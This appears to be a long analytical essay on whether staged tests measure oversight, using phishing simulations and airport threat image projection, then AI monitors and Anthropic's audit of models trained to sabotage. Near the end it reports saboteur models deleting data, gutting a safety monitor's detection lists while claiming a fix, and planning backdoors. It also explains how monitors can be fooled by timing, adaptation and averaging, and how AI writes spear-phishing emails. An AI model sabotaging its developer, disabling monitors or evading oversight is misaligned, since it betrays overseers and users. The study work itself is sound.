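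More detailed records of the same outcomes might not have helped much. CPS-VO's *USE* (2016), a progress report on the project, describes an earlier version of the analysis that compared scores with measures such as counts of infections and visits to blacklisted addresses. That version also found no relationship. Bugs in the monitoring software made the counts unreliable, so the researchers later used only whether each problem had occurred.

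Some of the same researchers later used the data to examine participants' confidence. People whose confidence better separated their right answers from their wrong ones were less likely to have malicious files (r = −0.27, p = 0.009). Knowing when to be unsure may protect people, but the researchers tested several measures against several outcomes, and this comparison also depends on the nine clean computers. The result is a reason to record reviewers' confidence in future tests, but it is not enough to show that confidence predicts harm.

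If defenders of a test can attribute any failed check to noisy outcomes, no result would ever count against the test. A fair check needs an outcome that phishing specifically causes, such as an employee entering a working password on a page that investigators later confirm is fraudulent. None of these studies links simulated clicks to confirmed compromises of the same people's accounts.

A large employer could test whether clicking on phishing simulations predicts real compromises. Suppose that phishing compromises the accounts of 100 of a company's 20,000 employees in a year, and that the 10% of staff who click most on simulations face twice the risk of their colleagues. They would account for about 18 of the 100 compromises, compared with 10 if their risk were the same as everyone else's. The company would have roughly a 70% chance of detecting that difference. A company with 2,000 employees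 would need about ten years to collect as many cases. Giving the frequent clickers extra protection during the study could hide the link, so either company would have to avoid doing so.

Reports would be quicker to study than successful attacks because employees report far more attacks than succeed. An employer that records the real attacks its staff report, as the company in Lain and colleagues' trial did, could check whether the people who report simulated attacks also report the real ones that reach them.

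### From rankings to catch rates

A test that ranks overseers correctly can still give the wrong catch rate. Neither Hakim and colleagues nor Pehlivanoglu and colleagues tried to match the rates in their two settings. That would be difficult because they measured suspicion in one setting and actions such as clicking in the other.

Breast screening still provides the clearest comparison of rates. Expert readers missed more than twice as many of the same cancers in clinical practice as in a session where cancers were common.

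Catch rates can also change because the mix of attacks changes. Suppose a developer tests two monitors on agents that delete files and agents that falsify results. Deletions make up 80% of the harmful transcripts in the test but only 20% in real use.

| | Deletions caught | Falsified results caught | Overall, in the test | Overall, in real use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor A | 95% | 40% | 84% | 51% |
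| Monitor B | 75% | 70% | 74% | 71% |

Both monitors catch each kind of sabotage at the same rate in real use as in the test. The test also correctly shows that falsified results are harder to catch. But its overall scores rank the wrong monitor first and overstate monitor A's catch rate by 33 points. If the developer publishes a rate for each kind of sabotage, others can calculate the overall rate for the mix they expect.

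A developer can get some evidence about a monitor's true hit rate from incidents that come to light in another way, such as through a customer complaint or a damaged database. The developer can run the monitor on the transcripts of those incidents, with the same instructions and settings it uses in deployment, and count how many it flags. There will usually be few incidents, so the estimate will be imprecise. If the monitor flags 8 out of 10, the 95% confidence interval for its hit rate runs from about 49% to 94%. The sample also leaves out incidents that left no other trace, so a monitor could pass this check and still miss sabotage that nobody ever notices.

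## Planted threats in airport baggage screening

Phishing researchers have had to check their tests against small samples and noisy records of how people behave outside the tests. Airports have far more data because they test on-duty screeners with planted threats every day and also send testers through the checkpoint with real prohibited items.

Airport screeners look at X-ray images of passengers' bags and decide which bags need a search. In threat image projection, software inserts a prerecorded X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a real bag. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether it planted one. If it did, the planted image disappears and the screener checks the bag again. If it didn't, a colleague inspects the bag. Screeners who miss a planted threat also get a message, as Hofer and Schwaninger explain in *Using Threat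 Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (2005), and the system records every hit and miss.

Airports adopted projection because real bombs are so rare that most screeners will never see one at work. Without planted threats, screeners would get almost no feedback and managers would have no hit rate to monitor. People also tend to miss more targets when they seldom find any. The idea is older than airport security, and Schwaninger and Wales quote a 1964 text about inserting artificial signals to keep radar operators and factory inspectors efficient. Laboratory evidence suggests that planting targets can improve detection. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had students search for rare letters on a screen. In one experiment, the students found 68% of the rare targets in ordinary trials and 76% when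 the researchers added trials with planted targets and feedback.

Projection scores also affect screeners' jobs. The European Union requires extra training for screeners who score below a threshold, and so does the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs most US checkpoints. Some airports reward or penalize screeners for their scores. Unreliable scores would therefore send the wrong screeners to extra training.

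### A million planted images and a thousand covert tests

The largest check of projection scores is *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (2025), in which Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analyzed cabin baggage screening at one European airport from July 2015 to June 2019. The software planted threats in 2.9% of images, and 728 screeners responded to about 1.2 million of them. The airport also recruited people to take prohibited items through the checkpoint without warning the screeners. Buser and colleagues compared 1,184 of these covert tests, involving 474 screeners, with the same screeners' projection scores.

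Screeners who caught more planted images also caught more smuggled items. Screeners whose projection scores were one standard deviation higher had about 1.5 times the odds of catching a smuggled item (hits divided by misses), with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1.25 to 1.7. Overall, screeners caught 79% of the smuggled items. Based on that average, a screener one standard deviation above the mean would catch about 85%, and one standard deviation below would catch about 72%.

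This difference is useful but not large. If projection scores follow a normal curve, the tenth of screeners with the lowest scores would catch about two thirds of smuggled items and account for about 16% of all misses. Retraining only those screeners would not address the other 84%. The correlation between a screener's score and the result of a single covert test is only about 0.15, partly because one pass or fail is a crude measure of skill. An earlier study that Buser and colleagues cite found a correlation of 0.31 in one dataset and none in another.

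The difficulty of the covert test mattered more than the screener's projection score. The airport's quality-control team rated each test's complexity on three levels. At the statistical model's baseline checkpoint and X-ray machine, an average screener would have an 82% chance of passing a test with a gun at the lowest level, 61% at the middle level and 35% at the highest. However, the team reviewed its ratings after learning the outcome, so a miss may have made a test seem harder.

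The correlation is limited evidence about skill. The system did not provide a usable false-alarm rate, because screeners also reject bags for ordinary reasons such as large bottles of liquid. Some screeners may therefore have done well on both tests simply because they flag more bags. Projection scores would then still be good predictors of who catches threats, but not of who can best tell threats from harmless objects. The scores also came from the six months before and after each covert test, so each score includes data collected after the result it is supposed to predict.

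Threat image projection is better for ranking screeners than for estimating how many threats they will catch. Screeners had a higher hit rate on planted images than in covert tests, where they missed about one threat in five. Buser and colleagues warn that a screener who catches 90% of planted images should not be expected to catch 90% of actual threats.

### How many planted items a score needs

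Buser and colleagues measured reliability by randomly splitting each screener's results in half and correlating the halves across screeners, repeating this 10,000 times. About 100 planted images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which they consider enough for a first indication or for comparing groups. They recommend at least 0.8 for decisions about individuals, such as mandatory retraining. Reaching 0.8 took 214 images on average, and reaching 0.9 took 481. The average screener saw 345 planted images in half a year.

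The figure of 100 applies only if the test is hard enough. In the first half-year, 93 images were enough for a reliability of 0.7, but in the last, it took 189. Over the four years the average hit rate rose and screeners' scores bunched together near the top, so it took more images to tell who was better. Buser and colleagues therefore advise airports to replace the easiest images when the average hit rate approaches 90%.

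Screeners' scores may have risen because they came to recognize the test items, rather than because they got better at finding threats. The airport's two image libraries held about 1,000 pictures each and showed every item from four angles, so they contained at most about 500 different items at a time. A screener who saw 345 pictures every half-year would have seen each item about five times in four years, even though the airport replaced at least a tenth of the pictures annually. Buser and colleagues could not separate this familiarity from real improvement. Developers who retrain an AI monitor on old planted transcripts and then test it on the same ones would have the same problem.

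The Spearman-Brown formula, used earlier for phishing emails, matched the airport's data closely. It also works for shortening a test, with r as the reliability of the original test and k as the new number of items divided by the old number. If 100 planted images give a reliability of 0.7, a test with ten images of the same kind has a k of 0.1, so its reliability is:

(0.1 × 0.7) / [1 + (0.1 − 1) × 0.7] = 0.07 / 0.37 = 0.19

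The last column of the table shows how often the better scorer in a random pair of screeners would really be better at detecting planted threats, if scores follow a normal curve.

| Planted items per person | Reliability | Better scorer is really better |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.10 | 60% |
| 10 | 0.19 | 64% |
| 20 | 0.32 | 69% |
| 50 | 0.54 | 76% |
| 100 | 0.70 | 82% |
| 200 | 0.82 | 86% |
| 400 | 0.90 | 90% |

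Ten images measure a screener's detection rate poorly because chance affects the score more than real differences between screeners do. If screeners catch 85% of planted images on average, a reliability of 0.7 at 100 images implies that their true hit rates typically differ from the average by about 5 percentage points. With ten images, chance alone typically moves a score by about 11 points.

An experiment that gives each reviewer ten planted acts of AI sabotage could therefore reveal very little about which reviewers are good, but it could still estimate how well the group does. Fifty reviewers who each judge ten planted actions make 500 judgments, enough to estimate an 80% hit rate to within about 3.5 points if the judgments are independent. But if all fifty reviewers see the same ten actions, the estimate may not apply to other actions.

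The reliability of 0.19 is a reason for caution, but it won't hold for every test, because reliability also depends on how much the participants differ. Airport screeners have all passed the same selection and certification, so their abilities are fairly similar, while those of the public vary more. In the phishing experiments by Canfield and colleagues, the consistency of people's scores reached 0.77 with only 19 phishing emails each. Those participants also all judged the same emails, whereas each screener gets a different random set of images, some easier than others. Researchers who want to rank AI reviewers should give them all the same planted actions and calculate the reliability from their own data.

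Too few planted items can also hide a real link between a test and later performance. Buser and colleagues had an average of 1,072 planted images per screener. With only ten, the correlation between projection scores and covert test results would have fallen by more than half, and they would have needed about five times as many covert tests to detect it equally well. If a small study of AI reviewers finds that scores on planted sabotage don't predict anything, the test may have been too short.

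### Detecting the threat or the insertion

A planted image can look artificial. The software may place a bomb so that it seems to pass through the heel of a shoe, or tilt it at an odd angle to the laptop and belt lying flat beside it. Screeners have told researchers that they sometimes spot planted threats for this reason. If this happened often, the score would partly measure how well screeners recognize the software's mistakes.

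Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, asked 51 screeners to rate 600 X-ray images from a European airport into which software had projected a threat. The screeners judged that 24% of the images had a visual flaw and 26% showed an implausible scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse, where no attacker would leave it. In total, 34% had at least one of these problems. The rate was 65% for threats projected onto loose items in a tray and 8% for threats projected onto a bag or suitcase.

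*Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (2025), by the same researchers, then tested whether the visual flaws made threats easier to find. In a simulated task, 83 other screeners searched the images. They detected threats at an odd angle more easily, but the study found no such effect for threats that seemed to pass through other objects. The researchers estimated that correcting the angle would raise the miss rate for an affected image by 6.5 percentage points. Since only about one image in six had this flaw, the airport's overall miss rate would rise from 11.7% to 12.8%.

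Screeners therefore seem to detect mostly the threat itself rather than signs of the insertion. An inflation of about one percentage point is also too small to explain why they do worse in covert tests. If the screeners in Buser and colleagues' study caught 90% of planted images, they did 11 points worse in covert tests, where they caught 79%. Implausible scenarios could matter more, because a gun on top of a purse is easy to see however well the software draws it. Riz à Porta and colleagues did not include those scenarios in their model.

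Some systems for checked luggage avoid the merging problem by showing a complete prerecorded image of a bag with a threat inside. Testers can inspect these images in advance and discard the unrealistic ones. They can also plant images of harmless bags to measure screeners' false-alarm rate.

Planted sabotage in AI transcripts may have similar flaws. Suppose a tester takes a transcript of an agent fixing a bug and inserts a step in which the agent copies a password file to an outside server. The agent's later steps were written before the insertion, so they never mention the copied file. The inserted command may also use a different coding style, or refer to a folder that appears nowhere else in the transcript. If testers instead tell a model to commit sabotage, its reasoning may contain traces of their instructions. A monitor could learn to flag any of these signs and still miss an agent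 that decides on its own to steal the password file.

Developers can check for this by inserting harmless steps with the same method. A monitor might flag 90% of transcripts with inserted sabotage, 30% of those with harmless insertions and 1% of untouched transcripts. Its sensitivity (d') would be 3.6 when measured against the untouched transcripts but 1.8 against the harmless insertions, so much of its apparent skill would come from detecting edits. Planting a complete transcript from an agent that carried out the harmful task would avoid mismatched steps, but the transcript could still contain traces of the testers' instructions.

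### High projection scores and failed covert tests

In June 2015, ABC News reported that undercover testers had taken mock explosives or banned weapons through US checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts, a failure rate of about 95%. One tester set off a metal detector, but the screeners who patted him down missed the fake bomb taped to his back (Fishel, Thomas and colleagues, *Undercover DHS Tests Find Security Failures at US Airports*, 2015). Government officials confirmed the results to CNN (*TSA screeners failed tests to detect explosives, weapons*, 2015).

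The official results are classified, but John Roth, the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, described the tests to Congress that November. In his testimony, *TSA* (2015), he said that auditors had tested eight airports and found consistent results, whereas ABC had described "Red Teams" and dozens of airports. The auditors had no special knowledge or training, so unusual skill is unlikely to explain the failures. Two years later, the failure rate in another round was still around 80%, according to an unnamed source quoted by Kerley and Cook in *TSA fails most tests in latest undercover operation at US airports* (2017).

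Outsiders can't compare these failures with the same screeners' projection scores, because the TSA keeps the scores secret. The scores are also incomplete. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in *Aviation Security* (2016) that nearly 14% of airports submitted no projection data in fiscal year 2013. Still, screeners with excellent projection scores could plausibly fail most covert tests, for several reasons.

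Projection tests only whether a screener notices a threat in an X-ray image of a bag, while Roth's auditors tested the whole checkpoint and found failures in technology, procedures and human judgment. Roth's later testimony, *Frustrated Travelers* (2016), also mentions the software that body scanners use to recognize suspicious objects. Suppose a checkpoint catches 90% of threats in bags but only 10% of threats on people's bodies. If testers hide nine in ten items on their bodies, the checkpoint will catch only 18% overall, even if projection scores accurately measure how well screeners read X-ray images.

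The reported result allows a rough check of this explanation. The testers failed in only three of 70 attempts. If even ten of the items had gone through the X-ray machine in bags, screeners with a 90% hit rate would have spotted about nine of them. So either nearly all the items avoided the X-ray machine, or screeners spotted far fewer than 90% of the ones that went through it, or staff failed to act on what they saw, but public information doesn't show which.

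Practice on a library of familiar guns and bombs may also raise screeners' scores on planted threats without making them much better at spotting an unfamiliar device. In another of Becker and colleagues' experiments, students searched for two rare letters, T and O. When all the planted targets were the same letter, students got better at finding that letter but not the other. Eye tracking in a later experiment showed that students looked first at shapes resembling the letter the researchers planted more often. The researchers deliberately chose very different letters, though, and practice with one kind of gun probably does help with another.

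Telling screeners whether a threat was planted could even make real threats easier to dismiss. Buser and colleagues note that screeners who see threats only through projection may wrongly assume that a bag is safe once the system says it planted nothing. An engineer who reviews AI transcripts could make the same mistake if nearly every past sabotage alert was a test. A company can guard against this by requiring reviewers to fully investigate every alert that the system says was not planted.

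### Covert tests are staged too

A covert test is closer to real smuggling than a projected image, because a person carries a physical object through a working checkpoint. But testers still choose the object, the hiding place and the moment. At the European airport, the quality-control team's covert tests used the same categories of items as the projected images. The agreement between the two scores therefore shows that one staged test predicts another. Neither test measures how many threats screeners miss when an attacker brings something outside those categories.

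Screeners can also find out that a covert test is under way. The TSA ran about 6,500 covert tests a year through its local offices, which recruited people to carry prohibited items. In 2015 it hired a contractor to run the same type of test at 40 airports, and at most of them the screeners did worse than in the local tests. GAO reports that TSA officials suspected the local tests had not stayed secret. Officials at seven of the ten airports GAO contacted said they had trouble finding testers the screeners wouldn't recognize, and some airports used new employees or staff from other government agencies. Zenko adds in *How Not to Red Team* that testers may give themselves away through their behavior or warn the screeners. TSA officials later said the gap between local and contractor results had narrowed after they discussed the contractor's findings with local managers.

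The size of the gap is classified, so we can't learn from this episode how much awareness raises a hit rate. It does show that a test can stop being secret years before its organizers notice. Companies that plant sabotage in reviewers' normal queues face the same risk if the planted transcripts always come from a test account or from colleagues on the safety team. They could compare their own test results with those of outsiders who use ordinary accounts, as the TSA did with its contractor.

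Airports could also measure what screeners miss without staging tests. Passengers sometimes forget a pocketknife in a bag, and an airport could search a random sample of cleared bags to see how many such items screeners missed. Developers could likewise ask experts to reread a random sample of transcripts that a monitor had passed. But this works only for fairly common problems. If one passed transcript in 10,000 contains sabotage, experts who reread 1,000 of them have only about a 10% chance of finding any, even if they recognize every case they read.

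## Attackers who adapt to their targets

Covert airport tests and phishing simulations measure an average success rate across attacks that testers chose. Real attackers have no reason to use the same mix. Those who know which attack works best can use it every time, and will succeed more often than the average suggests. But some attackers know less than the testers or have more to lose, and an overseer may do better against them than the test suggests.

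### The average lure and the best one

Suppose a company tests its staff with four phishing emails that fool 2%, 5%, 10% and 30% of readers, an average of about 12%. A criminal who knows about the fourth email will send only that one and fool 30%. The gap was similar at UC San Diego Health, where the best lure fooled 31% of recipients and the average one about 13%.

Training can lower the average without hindering this criminal. If the staff learn to ignore the three weaker emails completely, the average falls from 12% to 7.5%, but the fourth email still fools 30% of them.

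A criminal who doesn't know which lure works best can find out with a small test. If 40 people receive each email, the 30% lure will draw more clicks than the 10% lure about 98% of the time. Choosing a different lure for each person could work even better. If nobody falls for more than one of the four lures, an attacker who knew everyone's weakness would fool 47% of the staff. If everyone who falls for a weaker lure also falls for the strongest one, that attacker would still fool only 30%.

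Testers should therefore publish the result for the most successful attack beside the average, after retesting that attack on a new group of people. Without the retest, luck can inflate the result. If a company sends ten equally good phishing lures to 25 people each, and every lure actually fools 12% of people, the most successful one will appear to fool about 23% by chance. AI monitors also have a gap between average and worst-case results, since they catch attacks adapted to them less often than they catch fixed attacks.

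### Repeated attempts

An attacker who fails can often try again. How much this helps depends on whether a failed attempt ends the campaign. If each attempt succeeds with probability s and gets the attacker stopped for good with probability q, then over n attempts

P(success before being stopped) = s / (s + q) × [1 − (1 − s − q)ⁿ]

The table uses an overseer that lets through 5% of attempts.

| Chance that an attempt gets the attacker stopped | 1 attempt | Up to 10 attempts | Up to 50 attempts |
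|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 40% | 92% |
| 5% | 5% | 33% | 50% |
| 20% | 5% | 19% | 20% |
| 95% | 5% | 5% | 5% |

The overseer has the same 95% hit rate in every row. In the top row, it blocks attempts but the attacker keeps trying, like a criminal abroad whose emails are caught by a spam filter. In the bottom row, every blocked attempt ends in an arrest. A staged test that counts only blocked attempts gives the same result in both cases, so an organization also needs to know what happens after a catch. A company that blocks an AI agent's harmful action but lets the agent keep working is closer to the top row than one that pauses the agent and investigates.

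The formula assumes that attempts are independent. In practice, repetition helps most when the attempts differ or the overseer is inconsistent.

### Targeted emails written by people and by AI

Spear phishing adapts an email to its recipient. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) compared it with generic phishing on 101 people recruited around universities. The participants had agreed to receive targeted marketing emails and did not know the study was about phishing. Of those sent a generic email, 12% clicked. The rate was 54% for emails by human experts, 54% for fully automated AI emails, and 56% for AI emails that a person could correct.

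With about 25 people per group, the 95% confidence interval for a rate of 54% runs from roughly 35% to 72%. The experiment therefore shows a clear advantage for targeting but can't establish that AI equaled the experts. The experts also wrote one email for their whole group, while the AI wrote a separate one for each person. (The journal version, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (2026), reports the same 101 participants.)

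*Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023) describes an earlier experiment with 112 people. Emails written by the AI model GPT-4 drew clicks from 30% to 44% of recipients, and emails written with an expert method drew clicks from 69% to 79%. AI seems to have caught up within a year, partly because the expert emails did worse in the second experiment.

A much larger trial found a smaller effect. Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, sent emails to 7,741 employees of a German university. About half had public information online that an attacker could use. Most of these employees received targeted emails, and a random sample received generic ones for comparison.

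| Email sent to staff with public information online | Delivered | Clicked |
|---|---|---|
| Generic, written by a person | 283 | 4.9% |
| Generic, written by AI | 264 | 6.8% |
| Targeted, written by AI | 3,177 | 10.4% |
| Targeted, written by an expert | 99 | 24.2% |

These percentages are shares of delivered emails. The published figures for the first three rows are slightly lower because they divide by emails sent.

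AI targeting raised the click rate to about 1.8 times that of generic emails (95% confidence interval roughly 1.3 to 2.5). Czybik and colleagues report that it almost tripled clicks, and *AI Goes Phishing*, a summary from BIFOLD, one of the research institutes involved, gives a factor of 2.4. Both of these higher figures include staff with no public information, who received only generic emails and clicked on them less often than other staff did. The table excludes those staff.

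The expert's emails did more than twice as well as the AI's, although the expert had the same information and spent only seven minutes on each. This gap probably overstates people's advantage over current AI, because the researchers used small open-weight models to represent an attacker who avoids commercial services. In a small side trial, ChatGPT wrote better profiles. All the click rates may also be lower than they would be in an ordinary workplace, because the university had told its staff to expect a phishing exercise.

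More information about a person did not make the AI's emails more effective. Employees with short or medium profiles clicked on 12.7% and 12.1% of them, while those with the longest profiles clicked on 6.3%. Czybik and colleagues found that the emails based on long profiles used fewer concrete details. People with a large public presence may also be more careful. They clicked on generic emails less often too, but that difference could be due to chance.

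*Engineered Persuasion* (Francia, Hansen and colleagues, 2026) directly tested the effect of detail by showing 180 US workers AI-written phishing emails with four levels of information about the reader's job, from the employer's name alone to a coworker and a shared project. Each extra level raised the odds that participants said they would click by 28%. For example, if 20% said they would click at the lowest level, about 34% would say so at the highest. But participants grew suspicious when details were wrong, vague or out of place. They also knew that every email was fake, so the survey is better evidence of what makes an email convincing than of how many people would click at work.

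The kind of information an attacker uses may matter more than the amount. *A Lightweight Defense Mechanism against Next Generation of Phishing Emails* (2026) summarizes an 11-month study of about 9,000 staff in which emails using an organization's internal information had an entry rate of 9.76%, compared with 0.21% for those using outside information. *Impact of AI Personalization on Email Clicks and Conversions* describes a workplace experiment in which details about the organization led more people to complete the requested action than details about the individual did.

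A company that tests its staff with generic emails could therefore underestimate its exposure to targeted ones, by a factor of about two if they resemble the AI emails in the German trial and about five if they resemble the expert's. Targeted emails may also weaken its other defenses. The university's spam filter flagged only one of the 3,949 emails that the researchers exposed it to. In Francia and colleagues' study, as the email became more personal, fewer of the participants who would not click chose to report it, and more chose to delete it. With fewer reports, colleagues would get fewer warnings, and they might not recognize their own differently worded emails from a warning anyway. One report could still expose a whole campaign if the attacker reuses details across emails, and Czybik and colleagues note that the sender names would have exposed their own campaign.

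### What it costs to adapt

Cost limits which attacks are practical, so attackers don't always choose the one with the highest success rate. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* distinguishes attacks that cost almost the same however many people they reach from those that take effort for each person. The second kind is profitable only if the attacker can find unusually valuable victims. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) gives the example of guessing that a bank password is the name of the customer's dog. This might occasionally work, but learning the dog names of a million people would cost far more than the information is worth. Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, concludes that defending against every possible attack makes sense in high-assurance settings but not against criminals who need to profit from ordinary internet users.

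AI makes it much cheaper to target each person. Czybik and colleagues estimate that a targeted AI email costs about three cents. If an expert's time costs $20 an hour, the seven minutes spent on each email cost about $2.30. At the click rates in the table, a click costs about 30 cents with AI and nearly $10 with the expert. A criminal with thousands of targets would choose the AI emails even though they fool fewer people, while a spy who needs access to one person's account would choose the expert. Forecasting either attacker's success rate therefore requires considering the attacker's budget as well as the weakest point in the defense.

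### Tests that get harder

Like attackers, testers can adapt. According to *Covert Testing*, TSA's own account of its program, testers switch to harder methods once officers consistently discover the current ones. The testers have moved from fully assembled mock bombs to components, some as small as a pen cap.

Such a program keeps finding weaknesses, but its scores become hard to compare over time, as click rates do when a company changes its phishing lures. TSA said in *News & Happenings* (2008) that covert testing probes the system for vulnerabilities and "is not a test of how good our officers are." An agency that also wants to measure progress could keep part of each test set out of training and repeat those tests later.

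Harder tests are not necessarily more realistic. In 2019, the GAO found that one of the two TSA offices running covert tests chose its scenarios largely by professional judgment instead of using the agency's risk assessments, so the TSA had limited assurance that this office was testing the most likely threats. Adaptive tests also only confirm that attackers could use a weakness, which someone must then fix. The other office used the risk assessments, but the weaknesses it found were not always fixed. By September 2018, a process set up in 2015 to fix vulnerabilities had formally resolved none of the nine that the office had submitted. More recently, CBS News' *A security warning, buried* reported that the TSA had not responded to a classified audit of its checkpoints after five months.

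### When the staged attacker is too strong

Testers can also have advantages that real attackers lack. John Pistole, a former head of the TSA, argued in a 2015 interview carried by the radio station WFDD that the agency's "Red Team" testers know its procedures and the technical limits of its machines, while terrorists do not. Fortune (2015) likewise argued that testers know hiding places where screeners seldom look. These advantages are a good reason not to treat a red team's success rate as a forecast, but they don't explain that year's failures if, as Roth testified, his auditors had no special knowledge.

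An attacker who knows which of the four lures works best fools 30% of readers, while one who picks blindly and gets one try fools 12% on average. If half of all attackers know the best lure, the overall rate is 21%. A tester who tries all four and reports only the best result is predicting how often a well-informed attacker would succeed.

Getting that information requires useful feedback. In Rajivan and Gonzalez's *Creative Persuasion*, 105 people each wrote eight phishing emails, and 340 others sorted these emails from harmless ones. Attackers who stuck with certain strategies did better than those who kept switching. But the game decided at random whether to reward attackers for persuading a reader, so they couldn't learn which emails worked. The experiment shows that changing tactics without good feedback may not help, but it provides little evidence about attackers who can see who clicked.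 Some real attackers do seek feedback. A 2019 Quillette essay, written from a TSA screener's point of view, describes would-be terrorists and smugglers probing checkpoints to see what screening catches.

A probe is risky if getting caught has serious consequences. Schneier, in *TSA Not Detecting Weapons at Security Checkpoints*, repeats his 2008 argument that airport screeners only have to be good enough, because a person caught with a bomb faces the police. With G as the attacker's gain from success, L as the loss from getting caught, and H as the hit rate, an attack is worth attempting only if

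H < G / (G + L)

If the penalty for getting caught is nine times the value of success, a hit rate just above 10% is enough to deter the attacker, but with no penalty, only a perfect overseer would be. Schneier still considered the TSA's reported 95% failure rate bad, because an attacker can build a plot around odds like that. The corresponding 5% hit rate would be too low to deter an attacker even with the ninefold penalty. Attackers respond to the hit rate they expect, so news of a failed test could encourage attacks even if screening stays the same. The formula fails for attackers who don't care what happens to them.

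### Reading a quiet record

An absence of successful attacks can result from deterrence or from a lack of attackers, and we can't tell which from the record alone. In *Reassessing Airport Security*, Schneier argues that because screening fails so often, the main reason there have been no successful attacks on aircraft since 2001 is that there are few terrorists. Defenders of the TSA could credit deterrence instead.

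An adversary may also wait until oversight is weak. If an overseer catches 90% of attacks but is switched off for five days a year, it will catch about 89% of attacks that arrive at random and none from an adversary who knows when it is off and attacks only then. Waiting also helps against human overseers, who tend to miss a larger share of attacks when attacks are rare.

A log with no catches limits how many attempts there are likely to have been, but the limit depends on the overseer's hit rate. If attempts arrive at random, a year without a catch makes it unlikely that the expected number of catches was above about three. At a hit rate of 90%, that means at most 3 or 4 attempts a year. At 10%, it means as many as 30, of which about 27 would have succeeded. A company might not notice successful sabotage by an AI agent, whereas an airport would notice a successful bombing. If the 90% comes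 from a test with fixed attacks and the agent adapts to the monitor, the real hit rate could be much lower, and there could have been far more than 3 or 4 attempts.

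## Anthropic's audit of models trained to sabotage

An AI agent that waits for weak oversight can leave a clean log for months, so developers also examine a model before they release it. Anthropic does this with an alignment audit, testing the model in invented situations for signs that it would work against the company or its users. An audit evaluates the whole model rather than one action, but a clean result, like a clean log, could mean either that the model is safe or that the audit missed something.

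A blind auditing game is a staged test of an audit. One team trains some models to misbehave, mixes them with benign ones and gives them all to an auditor who doesn't know which are which. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes a game that tested Anthropic's audit with three saboteurs and two benign models.

### How the researchers made the saboteurs

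All five models came from a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that knew a lot about Anthropic's internal work and could recognize the company's code. To make a saboteur, the researchers gave this model real requests from inside Anthropic, along with instructions to sabotage the company. The model planned its sabotage in a private scratchpad and then responded. The researchers deleted the instructions and the scratchpad and trained a copy of the model on just the requests and the sabotaged responses, so the copy learned to sabotage without being told to. They also trained it on normal responses to requests unrelated to Anthropic.

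In one training example, the model was supposed to fix style errors in some code but deleted a folder of test data. In a subtler example, an employee asked whether an account needed administrator rights, and the model deliberately suggested narrower permissions that would not work.

The researchers trained two of the saboteurs with instructions to be subtle and the third with instructions to do as much damage as possible. They also trained one of the first two on invented documents in which Claude turns against Anthropic after seeing it violate safety rules. Treutlein and colleagues call all three overt saboteurs because they sometimes sabotaged openly and were not trained to evade an audit. The benign models were the starting model and a copy trained on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave.

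Before the game, the researchers had the starting model grade responses from all five models, including its own. It found no blatant sabotage by the benign models, but found flaws in their work that could have been subtle sabotage. Honest mistakes and subtle sabotage can look the same, which matters for every harder version of this test.

### Five correct verdicts in two hours

In the first stage of the audit, an automated agent called Petri invented situations for the models and played the other parts in them, using the same settings as in a real audit. It produced about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 starting instructions, scored them for various kinds of misbehavior and wrote a summary report on each model. In the second stage, a researcher, Sam Bowman, had two hours to examine the results and classify each model. Bowman is one of the paper's authors and has a similar role in Anthropic's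 real audits.

Bowman classified all five models correctly. He was more than 97% sure that each of the three saboteurs was trying to sabotage Anthropic, and said he would try hard to block the model's broad release. He put the chance below 50% for each of the two benign models, though both had shown some behavior that auditors would follow up in a real audit.

The models trained to sabotage left blatant evidence. In one transcript, a model had to repair a safety monitor that kept running out of memory and crashing. The model emptied the monitor's lists of patterns for deception and self-preservation, so the monitor could no longer detect either, and reported that the service was fixed. In another, a model mentioned its "actual hidden goal" of sabotaging Anthropic in its reasoning and considered whether the situation was a test.

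During the game, Bowman missed an example in which one saboteur, given the opening words "The next time I'm deployed," continued with a plan to insert vulnerabilities and backdoors. He still had enough other examples to identify the model.

### Evidence lost in summaries and averages

The automated agent's report and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs, the one trained to do maximum damage. The agent had also produced incriminating transcripts for the other two, and had almost always flagged them correctly when it judged them individually. But its overall summaries omitted these transcripts, and the two models' average scores were no worse than those of the benign models. Bowman found the evidence by reading the highest-scoring transcripts. A score for bizarre behavior was especially useful.

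An average score can hide a saboteur. Suppose a benign but erratic model gets the worst score, 10, on 100 of 1,000 transcripts and a 2 on the rest, for an average of 2.80. A saboteur that behaves the same way but also commits open sabotage in ten more transcripts, scoring 10 on each, averages 2.88. Two equally erratic benign models would typically differ by about 0.11 through chance alone, so the averages don't distinguish the saboteur from the benign model. But someone who reads 20 of the saboteur's 110 worst transcripts, chosen at random, has an 88% chance of seeing at least one of the ten. If the model clearly states a hidden goal there, that is stronger evidence of sabotage than a hundred erratic mistakes.

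Other parts of Anthropic's oversight lose evidence between the first flag and the human reader. Anthropic described how it monitors agents at work in an April 2026 risk update for its model Claude Mythos Preview. A second stage discards 95% of what one monitor flags, and a summarizing tool picks out about 30 cases a week for a researcher. When Anthropic planted five attacks in a day's traffic, the second stage passed on four (80%, with an exact 95% interval of 28% to over 99%). It did not pass on two real incidents that the monitor had flagged, in which the model accidentally deleted large numbers of computing jobs. Anthropic thinks this is probably because the second stage concentrates on higher-risk behavior.

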